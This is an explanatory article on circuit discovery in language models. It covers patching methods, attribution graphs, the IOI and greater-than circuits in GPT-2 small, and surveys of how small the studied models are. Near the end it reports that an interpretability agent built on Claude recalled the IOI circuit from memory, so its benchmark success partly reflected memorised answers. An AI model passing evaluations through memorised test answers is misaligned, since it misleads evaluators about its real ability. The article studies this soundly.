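# Which models circuit-discovery research studies, and why most of them are small

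## What circuit discovery does and what it needs from a model

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can follow. Researchers pick one behaviour of a network, which may be as narrow as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for the internal parts that produce it. Much of the published work studies language models with between about 100 million and a few billion parameters, though a few company teams have studied production-scale models. The methods partly explain this pattern, because they all require access to the internals of a running model, which takes both permission and hardware.

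### The parts of a language model

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. It computes these logits using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every prompt. The intermediate results of this computation are called activations, and they change with the prompt.

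The computation runs through a stack of layers: 12 in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 80 in Chinchilla 70B, a much larger model from Google DeepMind. For each token the model carries a long list of numbers, a vector, and every layer adds something to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in their survey *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update in this form:

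vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Several parallel attention heads produce the attention output. Each head assigns a weight to the current token and every earlier one, then brings in information from them in proportion to those weights, so heads move information between positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The units between the two matrices are the neurons. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains, the stream at any point is the sum of the earlier parts' outputs, because heads and MLPs only add to it, so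 it makes sense to ask what a single head contributed.

### What counts as a circuit

One can draw a model as a graph, with attention heads, MLPs or smaller units as nodes and the values that pass between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of those nodes and edges that accounts for a specific behaviour. *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024) gives essentially this definition.

Rai and colleagues illustrate the idea with the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. In "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", the model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the likely next token is "urs". A "previous token head" in an early layer stores, at the position of "urs", the information that the preceding token was "D". At the second "D", an "induction head" in a later layer uses that information to raise the logit of "urs". The circuit consists of the two heads and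 the connection between them.

Circuits are less clear-cut in larger cases. Neel Nanda, a prominent researcher in the field, calls "circuit" a "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined term" in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. The result also depends on choices the researcher makes beforehand. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists how to draw the graph, how to select edges, and how to measure faithfulness, meaning how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. In the usual workflow, a researcher assembles examples of a task, runs an algorithm over them and gets one circuit back. This assumes that the model handles all the examples in the same way, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) objects that no step checks whether it does.

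### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Most circuit discovery relies on activation patching, which means replacing one internal value with its value from another prompt and measuring how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the example prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, where the answer is "Paris", and store the activations of every component of interest, such as the output of each attention head. This is the clean run.
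2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, where the answer is "Rome", and record the logits. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again. When the computation reaches one chosen head, overwrite that head's output with the stored Eiffel Tower value, then let the later layers carry on from there. This is the patched run.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
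5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other components.

For step 4 Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", rescaled against the two unpatched runs:

effect = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run. The effect is then 2/8, or 0.25, which means that patching that one head's output moves the model a quarter of the way back to "Paris".

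The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a high score can identify components that deal with the landmark. The test will miss components that handle English or register that the answer should be a place. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same point with prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. Patching between these prompts will not reveal the components that represent the fact that the answer is a country.

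The direction of the patch matters too. Putting clean values into a corrupted run, as above, finds activations that are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted values into a clean run finds activations that are necessary to maintain it. Suppose a component C works only if A and B both supply the right input. Restoring A alone then achieves nothing, because B is still wrong, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, and corrupting just one has no effect. Real models contain such redundancy. Some "backup" heads become active only when a researcher disables the heads that normally do the job, which makes the normal heads look less important than they are.

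How researchers corrupt the prompt also affects the result. When Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, adding random noise to the landmark's tokens produced peak effects two to five times as high as swapping in another landmark. A careful study therefore needs many prompt pairs and often patches in both directions. To confirm a proposed circuit, researchers then corrupt everything outside it at once and check that the behaviour remains. These steps require many runs of the model, and testing every small component of a large model can take too much compute to be practical.

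### Attribution patching and attribution graphs

Attribution patching avoids most of those runs by estimating the effects of many patches at once. It relies on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output measure would change if one nudged a given activation. A single backward pass, the same operation that developers use in training, yields this rate for every activation in the model. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda multiplies it by the size of the change that the patch would make:

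estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient in the corrupted run

Two forward passes and one backward pass then give an estimate for every component, and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the same formula to the connections between components. The estimate assumes that the model responds linearly, so it is inaccurate where the response is nonlinear. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two ways it misses important components: attention weights can be so close to their limit that the gradient is nearly zero, and a component's direct and indirect effects can almost cancel. Most of the error may come from a few sources. In tests on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) attributes 80% of the error to four components, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026)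 finds that one additional term in the approximation captures most of it. The usual advice is to use attribution patching as a filter and check its top candidates with exact patches.

Heads and neurons are awkward units for this work, since a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. A feature dictionary is a trained set of directions used to express a model's internal values as a few active features that are easier to interpret. One feature that Dunefsky and colleagues found in GPT-2 small responds to fragments of Polish surnames such as "kowski" and "owsky". The two main kinds of dictionary are sparse autoencoders, which reproduce the activations they receive, and transcoders, which take an MLP's input and reproduce its output, so that a researcher can put the transcoder in the MLP's place. Training for both penalises total feature activity, which keeps most features at zero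 on any given token. The dictionaries have many features (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 each), and training one can require running the model over billions of tokens. When Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which was which, they judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable.

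An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, how such features influence each other and the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic build these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can also write to later ones. They replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt, and hold the attention weights fixed. The modified model then gives exactly the original output, and one feature's influence on another equals the first feature's activity times the strength of the connection between them. In one example, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path to the answer from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group, through features that promote that word's first letter.

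A raw graph can have millions of connections. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing a fifth of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and they still need labels and grouping, work that *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) calls labour-intensive and tries to automate. Anthropic's announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. They are partial because the attention weights are frozen, so a graph records what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. The model used to build the graph can also match the original model's output through a different mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

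### Access and computing power

These methods require both access, which is the permission and means to read and change a model's internal values, and computing power, which is the hardware to hold and run the model. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, name the lack of each as a practical obstacle to research on large models. A researcher can easily have one without the other. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, but few people have a machine that can run it. With a closed-weight model, only the developer and those it admits can inspect the parameters. Anthropic's Claude models are closed-weight, so a paying customer can send them prompts to run on Anthropic's hardware but cannot patch a head.

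Ordinary commercial interfaces return text, sometimes with token probabilities. They do not return intermediate activations or gradients, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note, and circuit discovery requires at least the activations. Activation patching reads activations and writes them back in the middle of a run, attribution patching also needs gradients, and training a dictionary requires activations from a very large body of text.

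*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes levels of access to a model. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds limited internal information, and white-box access covers everything, including weights, activations and gradients. According to the paper, mechanistic interpretability requires more than black-box or grey-box access. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, which lets an outsider run any process on the model without being able to copy its parameters. That would be enough for circuit discovery, so a researcher doesn't need to have the weights if whoever has them is willing to run the experiments.

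Memory is the first hardware constraint. Researchers commonly load models at 16-bit precision, or two bytes per parameter, so the memory needed to load a model can be calculated from its parameter count. The last column assumes GPUs with 80 GB of memory, like the Nvidia A100 and H100 cards found in well-equipped laboratories.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for parameters | 80 GB GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
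| GPT-2 small | 124 million | about 0.25 GB | 1 |
| 8B model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| 70B model | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| 405B model | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider models of up to 70 billion parameters feasible for laboratories with such cards. They consider larger models much harder to study, because these have to be split across several machines and the experiment's code has to work with the split.

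Activations and gradients need memory beyond the figures in the table. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At two bytes each, one copy takes 5.4 GB. Attribution patching over all of them uses clean values, corrupted values and gradients, and holding all three sets at once would take about 16 GB. Together with 140 GB of parameters, that would nearly fill two cards, not counting anything stored from the attention heads.

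The memory a model needs depends on its number of parameters, but "size" can also refer to how well a model performs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic and professional subjects. The two measures rank models differently because newer small models outperform older large ones. Developers have improved their training data and methods, and some use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and Google's Gemma 2 2B, from 2024, have similar parameter counts but very different exam scores. The size gap between the models that researchers study and the strongest in existence can therefore look quite different depending on the measure.

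## Counts of the models that papers study

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues counted the models that interpretability researchers study and compared them with the strongest available by exam score and parameter count. Their survey covers work up to 2024 and is part of the ICLR 2025 paper that introduced NNsight, a software library, and NDIF, a shared computing service, for experiments on large models. The evidence on later papers is thinner and comes from a few reviews and a small sample of individual studies.

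### The survey of 184 papers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues started with the 411 works cited in Ferrando and colleagues' 2024 review of interpretability research. They removed works from before 2019, along with surveys, tutorials, model cards and other works without experiments. They also removed papers that experimented only on closed-weight models, custom models or architectures other than the transformer. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they took the open-weight model with the most parameters and looked up its MMLU score.

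Every MMLU question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. A model that knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest will score:

expected score = k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 40% gives k = 0.2, so a model that scores below 40% does no better than one that knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest.

Of the surveyed papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40%. Meta released its first Llama models that month, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Before then, researchers had few capable open-weight models to choose from, which explains some of the earlier gap but not why most papers still used weak models afterwards. Only a few papers studied models that score 70% or more. Two recent ones used Yi-34B and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which score closer to Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open-weight model at the time, but still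 below it.

The comparison by parameter count uses medians. For each year, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues divided the median size of newly released open-weight language models by the median size of the models in that year's papers. The release data came from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models. The ratios in their figure, in order of year, are:

| Year | Median released size / median studied size |
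|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.7 |
| 2020 | 2.7 |
| 2021 | 10.8 |
| 2022 | 67.7 |
| 2023 | 4.8 |
| 2024 | 10.3 |

The survey paper describes this as a growing disparity, from 2.7 times at the start to 10.3 times in 2024. The growth was not steady, since the ratio had already reached 10.8 in 2021.

The 2022 ratio of 67.7 is probably not a reliable measure of research habits, because it fell by a factor of fourteen the next year and habits are unlikely to change that fast. The median size of new releases can change quickly, because it depends on which models happen to come out. Several very large open-weight models appeared in 2022, including BLOOM with 176 billion parameters and OPT with 175 billion, while many prominent 2023 releases were much smaller, such as Mistral 7B and most of the Llama models. If researchers also adopted the 2023 models quickly, the median studied size would have risen just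 as the median released size fell. The yearly samples are also small, averaging about 31 papers (184 over six years). Without 2022, the ratio is about 3 in the first two years and between roughly 5 and 11 after that.

The ratio also doesn't show whether researchers moved to larger models. If the median released model grew from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters and the median studied model grew from 100 million to 1 billion, the ratio would stay at 10, even though researchers were studying models ten times as large.

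### How reliable the survey is

The survey covers research on model internals in general, of which circuit discovery is only a part. Many interpretability papers train a probe, a small classifier that tests whether a model's activations contain some piece of information. Probing only requires reading activations, so it takes far fewer runs of the model than activation patching. Circuit papers may therefore use smaller models than the survey's average, but the survey doesn't report them separately.

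The survey's exclusions affect both ends of the size range. It excludes papers that used only closed-weight models, and so misses company research on in-house models, some of which are among the largest anyone has studied. It also excludes custom models, including the tiny transformers that researchers train for a single experiment. The survey is best read as describing how researchers use the open-weight models available to them.

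Counting only the largest model in each paper makes the studied models look bigger than they typically are. For example, in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looks for small groups of attention heads in models with 51 million to 7 billion parameters. The most detailed causal tests are on the 51-million-parameter model, which Xu trained six times from different random starting points. Under the survey's rule, this paper would count as a study of a 7-billion-parameter model, which is about 137 times the size of the model tested in most detail.

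Some models had no published MMLU score, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimated one from models with similar parameter counts. Most of the models without scores were relatives of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words and does not write text from left to right. Size is a poor guide to exam performance across model generations, as the comparison between GPT-2 XL and Gemma 2 2B showed. The error probably matters little for the 40% threshold, though, because BERT-style models typically have a few hundred million parameters, and open models of that size from the same period score close to chance.

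The reliance on a single review is harder to correct for. Its writers chose what to cite for their own purposes, and because the review dates from 2024, the last ratio in the table may cover only part of that year's work. The people who did the counting also had a stake in the result, because their paper offers NDIF as a remedy for the gap it measures. They published their data and code, so others can check the count. *NDIF*, a later poster from Northeastern University about the same service, restates the survey of 184 papers without adding newer ones and puts the gap between commonly studied models and frontier systems at 40% on MMLU.

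Despite these problems, the finding that most papers studied weak models seems fairly reliable. The largest-model rule biases the count against this finding, and errors in the estimated scores are unlikely to move many papers across the 40% line. The yearly size ratios are much less reliable, especially as evidence of a trend.

### Counts in reviews from 2026

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) gives a more recent count for one topic. It reviews 337 papers on the syntactic knowledge of transformer language models, with a cut-off of 31 July 2025. A Google Scholar search and the references of six earlier reviews gave 636 candidates before screening, so the sample depends less on one group's reading list than the 184-paper survey's does.

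Graichen and colleagues recorded 3,074 results and the model behind each. BERT alone accounts for 30% of them, and BERT with its variants for 58%. The four most-studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT) account for 62%. Graichen and colleagues counted model families and did not report sizes here, but these four are all small by current standards. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and the other three each have fewer than 400 million. At least 62% of the results therefore come from models with no more than 1.5 billion parameters.

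These are percentages of results, so a paper that reports many results carries more weight than one that reports a few. In one part of the review's analysis, for example, a single study supplied 77% of the accuracy scores on grammatical agreement. But counting by paper gives a similar breakdown of model types. About 59% of the papers studied only BERT-like models, 28% studied only models that predict the next token, and 13% studied both.

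The review also covers much more than circuit papers. It classes 140 of the 337 papers as mechanistic, a label it gives to almost any study of a model's internal dynamics, including many that observe without intervening. Only 19% of studies use interventional methods, which include activation patching. The field has been moving away from BERT. Papers on the topic peaked in 2022, and next-token models have dominated in more recent years. Graichen and colleagues think BERT drew so much attention because it was available early, performed well and suited many research questions.

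Estimated MMLU scores will have affected the early years of the 184-paper survey most, when BERT-style models were most common, but the 60.6% figure covers only papers from February 2023 on.

Other reviews from 2026 describe the same pattern in words. For *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) extracted four items from each source, including the scale of the models tested. They conclude that most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks, and they see a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 small and explaining planning or deception in a frontier system. Their review maps the field and does not assess the quality of individual studies, so their conclusion is an informed summary and carries less weight than a measurement.

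Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. The size gap is separate, and closing one would not necessarily close the other. By mid-2024, as Barez and colleagues note, sparse autoencoders had already extracted features from models with billions of parameters, but a list of features doesn't explain how the model combines them to produce a behaviour.

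### Circuit papers since June 2025

None of these counts covers circuit-discovery papers separately, and most of the work they cover predates mid-2025. A search for papers from June 2025 onwards that find a circuit, or patch activations, in a pretrained language model found only three whose model sizes could be confirmed. The search was not exhaustive, and two of the three papers have the same author. Three papers are too few for a meaningful median or a breakdown by size and affiliation.

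*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* comes from a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt. It examines five models from Pythia, a family of open-weight models that the research group EleutherAI built to study how language models develop during training. The other two papers are by Xu, who lists no institution. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* covers the 51-million-parameter model described above, a replica of GPT-2 small, and several models with around a billion parameters or more. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) follows three of these larger models through training.

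Two other studies of model internals are useful for comparison, although they are not included in the count of circuit papers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examines how models count the characters in a word, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) analyses how they represent information.

| Paper | Subject | Model families | Smallest | Largest |
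|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Circuits | Pythia | 70M | 1.4B |
| Xu, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* | Circuits | Custom, GPT-2 replica, Pythia, OLMo, OLMoE | 51M | 7B (1B active) |
| Xu, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* | Circuits | Pythia, OLMo, OLMoE | 1B | 7B (1B active) |
| *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* | Character counting | Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3 | 2B | 9B |
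| *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* | Representations | Gemma 3, GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 | 1.5B | 27B |

The table gives two sizes for OLMoE because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 sub-networks, called experts, in place of a single MLP, and uses eight of them for each token. All 7 billion parameters have to be in memory, but only about 1 billion take part in processing each token. A paper's size band can therefore depend on which parameters are counted. All three circuit papers stay below 3 billion by active parameters, but both of Xu's papers move into the 3-to-14-billion band if total parameters are used instead. A larger tally would need to use one measure throughout, and total parameters would be better for questions about memory.

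The Darmstadt group could have used larger models from the same family, since Pythia extends to 12 billion parameters. The largest model it studied has 1.4 billion, about 290 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. But a count of largest models does not measure the size of an experiment, and the group ran a large one on these small models. It sorted prompts into four bands by how common their words were in the training data, and added a mixed control set. It then extracted circuits three times for each set in each model, for a total of 75 circuits. Xu's study of training likewise involved 30 runs, at ten stages of training in each of three models, which was possible only because the developers had released intermediate versions.

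The two comparison studies use larger models and also report their hardware. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* ran twelve models, half of them tuned to follow instructions, on one GPU with 48 GB of memory. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* explains how it chose its models. It took the latest release from each of several prominent open-weight families and used the largest model in that release that would run on a single A100, the biggest GPU available for the study. Its seven models have a median size of 13 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1, it used the 8-billion-parameter version because the next size up, 70 billion, is too big for one A100.

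Two more circuit papers have known model families. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) patches activations in GPT-2 and OLMo models, and *Architecture, Not Scale* compares circuits across Pythia and Qwen2.5. Of these two and the three circuit papers in the table, four use Pythia, three use OLMo or its mixture-of-experts version, and two use GPT-2 or a replica. This sample is also very small, but it suggests that researchers return to a few familiar families even when many newer ones are available.

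### How much of each model a study examines

Parameter counts also don't show how finely researchers examine a model. Even GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 connections between its heads, MLPs and residual stream, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). Exact patching would need a separate forward pass for each connection.

Many papers avoid this cost by using a refined form of attribution patching called EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. To reduce the errors that come from relying on the gradient at a single point, EAP-IG takes it at several points on a straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs and averages the results:

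estimated effect = change in activation · average gradient along the line

The number of passes depends on how many points the researcher chooses, not on how many connections the model has. This makes the method practical for studies that look for many circuits, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it to measure how consistent circuits are and how specific they are to one task.

Of eleven circuit papers from the same search, five use attribution patching. They are *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*; *Discursive Circuits* (2025), on relations between pieces of text; *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), on the concept of living things; *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), on refusals; and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), on editing what a model knows. Four others patch values directly, and Xu's two papers switch off groups of heads and measure how much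 worse the model performs.

Edge attribution patching takes less computation than exact activation patching, but it doesn't always work. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why models make mistakes with balanced parentheses, tried it first, but the resulting circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour well enough. The study went back to exact activation patching and reduced the computation by searching only among the attention heads and keeping every MLP in the circuit. *APP* (2025), which prunes the model to speed up the search, also describes circuit discovery as computationally intensive. Researchers with a fixed amount of computation can therefore study a smaller model in detail or a larger one more coarsely, and a count of model sizes doesn't show how detailed each study was.

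## GPT-2 small: the standard test model

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Papers give its size as either 117 million or 124 million parameters because OpenAI published the lower figure in 2019 and later corrected it. The 12 layers hold about 85 million parameters, and the vectors for the model's 50,257 tokens hold another 39 million, which adds up to the higher figure.

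In 2022, when much stronger models already existed, Wang, Variengien and colleagues published an unusually complete circuit analysis of GPT-2 small. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the model picks the right name to finish a sentence. Other researchers then began to test new methods against this circuit and a later one for comparing years, treating both as known answers.

### The indirect object identification circuit

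The task, known as IOI, is to finish a sentence with the right name. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

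A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one that is left. GPT-2 small does something similar with 26 heads, which Wang and colleagues sort into seven classes. Five of the classes do the main work:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record where the name appeared before.
2. Induction heads record the same thing by another route. Previous token heads have already copied information about the first "John" to the next word, "went", and the induction heads find it there.
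3. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") read this record from the second "John" and pass it to the name mover heads.
4. Three name mover heads attend to the earlier names. The signal from the S-inhibition heads steers them away from "John", so they attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

An attention head determines where it attends by comparing a query, computed at the current token, with a key from each earlier token. In the last two steps, the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that they match "John" less well. The S-inhibition heads send information about both the name and its position, and the position has the larger effect.

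The other two classes are negative and backup name mover heads. The two negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps because this makes the model less confident when it is wrong. The eight backup name mover heads take over the copying only when the regular name movers stop working. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three regular name movers, the logit difference fell by just 5%.

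They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component sends to another and leaves its other connections alone. The replacement values came from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. The team then looked for heads that affected those heads, and continued back towards the input. They also tested what individual heads do. The name movers, for example, copied more than 95% of the names in a separate test, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

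### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the sentences with three unrelated names. The average keeps general information, such as where a name belongs, but not which name it is. They then measured F, the average logit difference between the right and wrong names.

| Criterion | Question | Result |
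|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How close is F for the circuit to F for the model? | 3.10 against 3.56, a gap of 0.46 or 13% |
| Completeness | Do the two still match after losing the same heads? | Small gaps for random sets and whole classes, but up to 3.09 for sets found by a search |
| Minimality | Does every head in the circuit contribute? | Each changes F by at least 1% of the model's 3.56 |

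The circuit did worst on completeness, a criterion meant to catch redundant mechanisms that a circuit leaves out. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism and needs only one. A circuit with one copy is perfectly faithful, but if that copy is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works. For the IOI circuit, a search for the set of heads whose removal would most separate the circuit's logit difference from the model's found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. This suggests that the 26 heads leave out something the model can use.

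Measuring faithfulness alone does little to reveal that a circuit is incomplete. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's F, closer than the full circuit did, but random removals showed that it was less complete. The role of the MLPs is also unexplained. The model can still do the task without any one MLP after the first, but not when all of them are removed.

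The circuit suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model rules out names that appear twice, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised how often the model ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4% of cases. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

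### The greater-than circuit

The IOI analysis concentrated on attention heads. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found a circuit in the same model that depends mainly on MLPs. They considered the model's size ideal for detailed work with expensive methods, although it meant that they had to choose a simple task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. They scored it as follows:

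probability difference = total probability of later years − total probability of all other years

In the circuit, several attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs in the last four layers raise the probability of later years. For the corrupted prompts, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to "01", which makes nearly every end year valid. The full model's average score was 81.7%. The score fell to 72.7% when only the circuit received the real start year, and to −36.6% when only the rest of the model received it, which means the model favoured impossible end years.

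### Scoring algorithms against known circuits

Finding these circuits by hand took a lot of patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this part of the work with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph of the model and works back from the output:

1. Replace the value carried by one connection with its value from a corrupted prompt.
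2. Measure how much further this moves the output probabilities from those of the full model.
3. If the change is below a chosen threshold, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Move on to the next connection, with all earlier deletions still in place.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC by comparing the circuits it found with the published ones. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately, and each connection is either in the published circuit or not. They could therefore count how many of the published circuit's connections ACDC kept, and how many it kept that were not in the circuit.

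On greater-than, ACDC found all five types of component but only about a quarter of the connections. It kept 68, all among the 262 in the published circuit. On IOI, an eight-minute run on one A100 found nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit, but missed the negative name movers. A lower threshold recovered them, along with several heads that the IOI paper does not mention. Sawant and Krejčí write that ACDC rediscovered "complete circuits" for both tasks, which overstates these results.

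Conmy and colleagues also built part of the reference circuit they used for scoring. The original IOI analysis describes how classes of heads interact but does not list every connection, so they joined every head in one class to every head in the next and added the MLPs, which gave 1,041 connections. They warn that the published circuits probably contain unnecessary connections and lack some important ones. An algorithm that finds a real connection missing from the reference circuit therefore loses points for it.

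More recently, researchers have used known circuits to evaluate AI systems that do interpretability research. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments and explains what each part of a circuit does. They compared its explanations with six published analyses, three of which were of GPT-2 small. The agent did fairly well, but when they asked Claude about the IOI circuit without any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number from memory. Scrambling the experimental results eventually made the agent much less accurate, so it was not relying on memory alone. Still, IOI is now so well known that a good score on it is weak evidence that a language model can analyse an unfamiliar circuit.

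### The greater-than replication

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire used the greater-than circuit to test a newer method. It trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and built an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It then examined how the most influential features behaved across about 100 start years.

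Several features promote larger numbers, much as the MLPs do in the original account. One new feature promotes even end years when the start year is odd, and also responds just before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons". Another promotes multiples of five, and a third promotes numbers ending in 2 after some start years ending in 1.

The results were less tidy than the first account. The most influential feature for one of the answers promoted large numbers almost regardless of the start year. Another feature affected the output only when the start year was 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

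These differences may arise because the original analysis missed real parts of the mechanism, or because the new method picked up features that matter little to the task. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, whereas the original study combined results from many, and Goodfire suggests that using more prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Its analysis also relies on how much each feature adds to the logits and on the texts that activate it most. A more direct test would be to switch off the parity feature in the original model and check whether even years become less likely. Without such tests, a disagreement between the two analyses doesn't show whether the original analysis or the new method is wrong.

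### Why researchers keep using it

The most obvious reason to study GPT-2 small is that it needs little compute and can run on an ordinary laptop. Exact measurements still take a lot of compute at this size. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) estimates that measuring every connection takes two forward passes per connection per prompt. For 100 prompts, GPT-2 small would need about 6.5 million passes. The paper calculates exact effects only for this model and uses approximations for a model with about a billion parameters.

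Researchers also choose GPT-2 small because they can compare their findings with existing results. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose IOI on GPT-2 small partly so that it could draw on earlier work on the circuit. The task also has one-word answers that are easy to mark. Comparisons still need care. That study reports an accuracy of 79.7%, far below the 99.3% in the original IOI paper, probably because it uses a stricter measure. The original paper counts an answer as correct if the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

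The main objection is that a method tuned on one weak model may not work on others. ACDC's results show how this can happen. Conmy and colleagues also tested it on two tiny transformers they compiled from programs, one to reverse a list and one to calculate proportions, so the correct circuits are known by construction. The table gives scores for two ways of corrupting a connection. A score of 1 means perfect separation of right and wrong connections, and 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

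| Known circuit | Values from corrupted prompts | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
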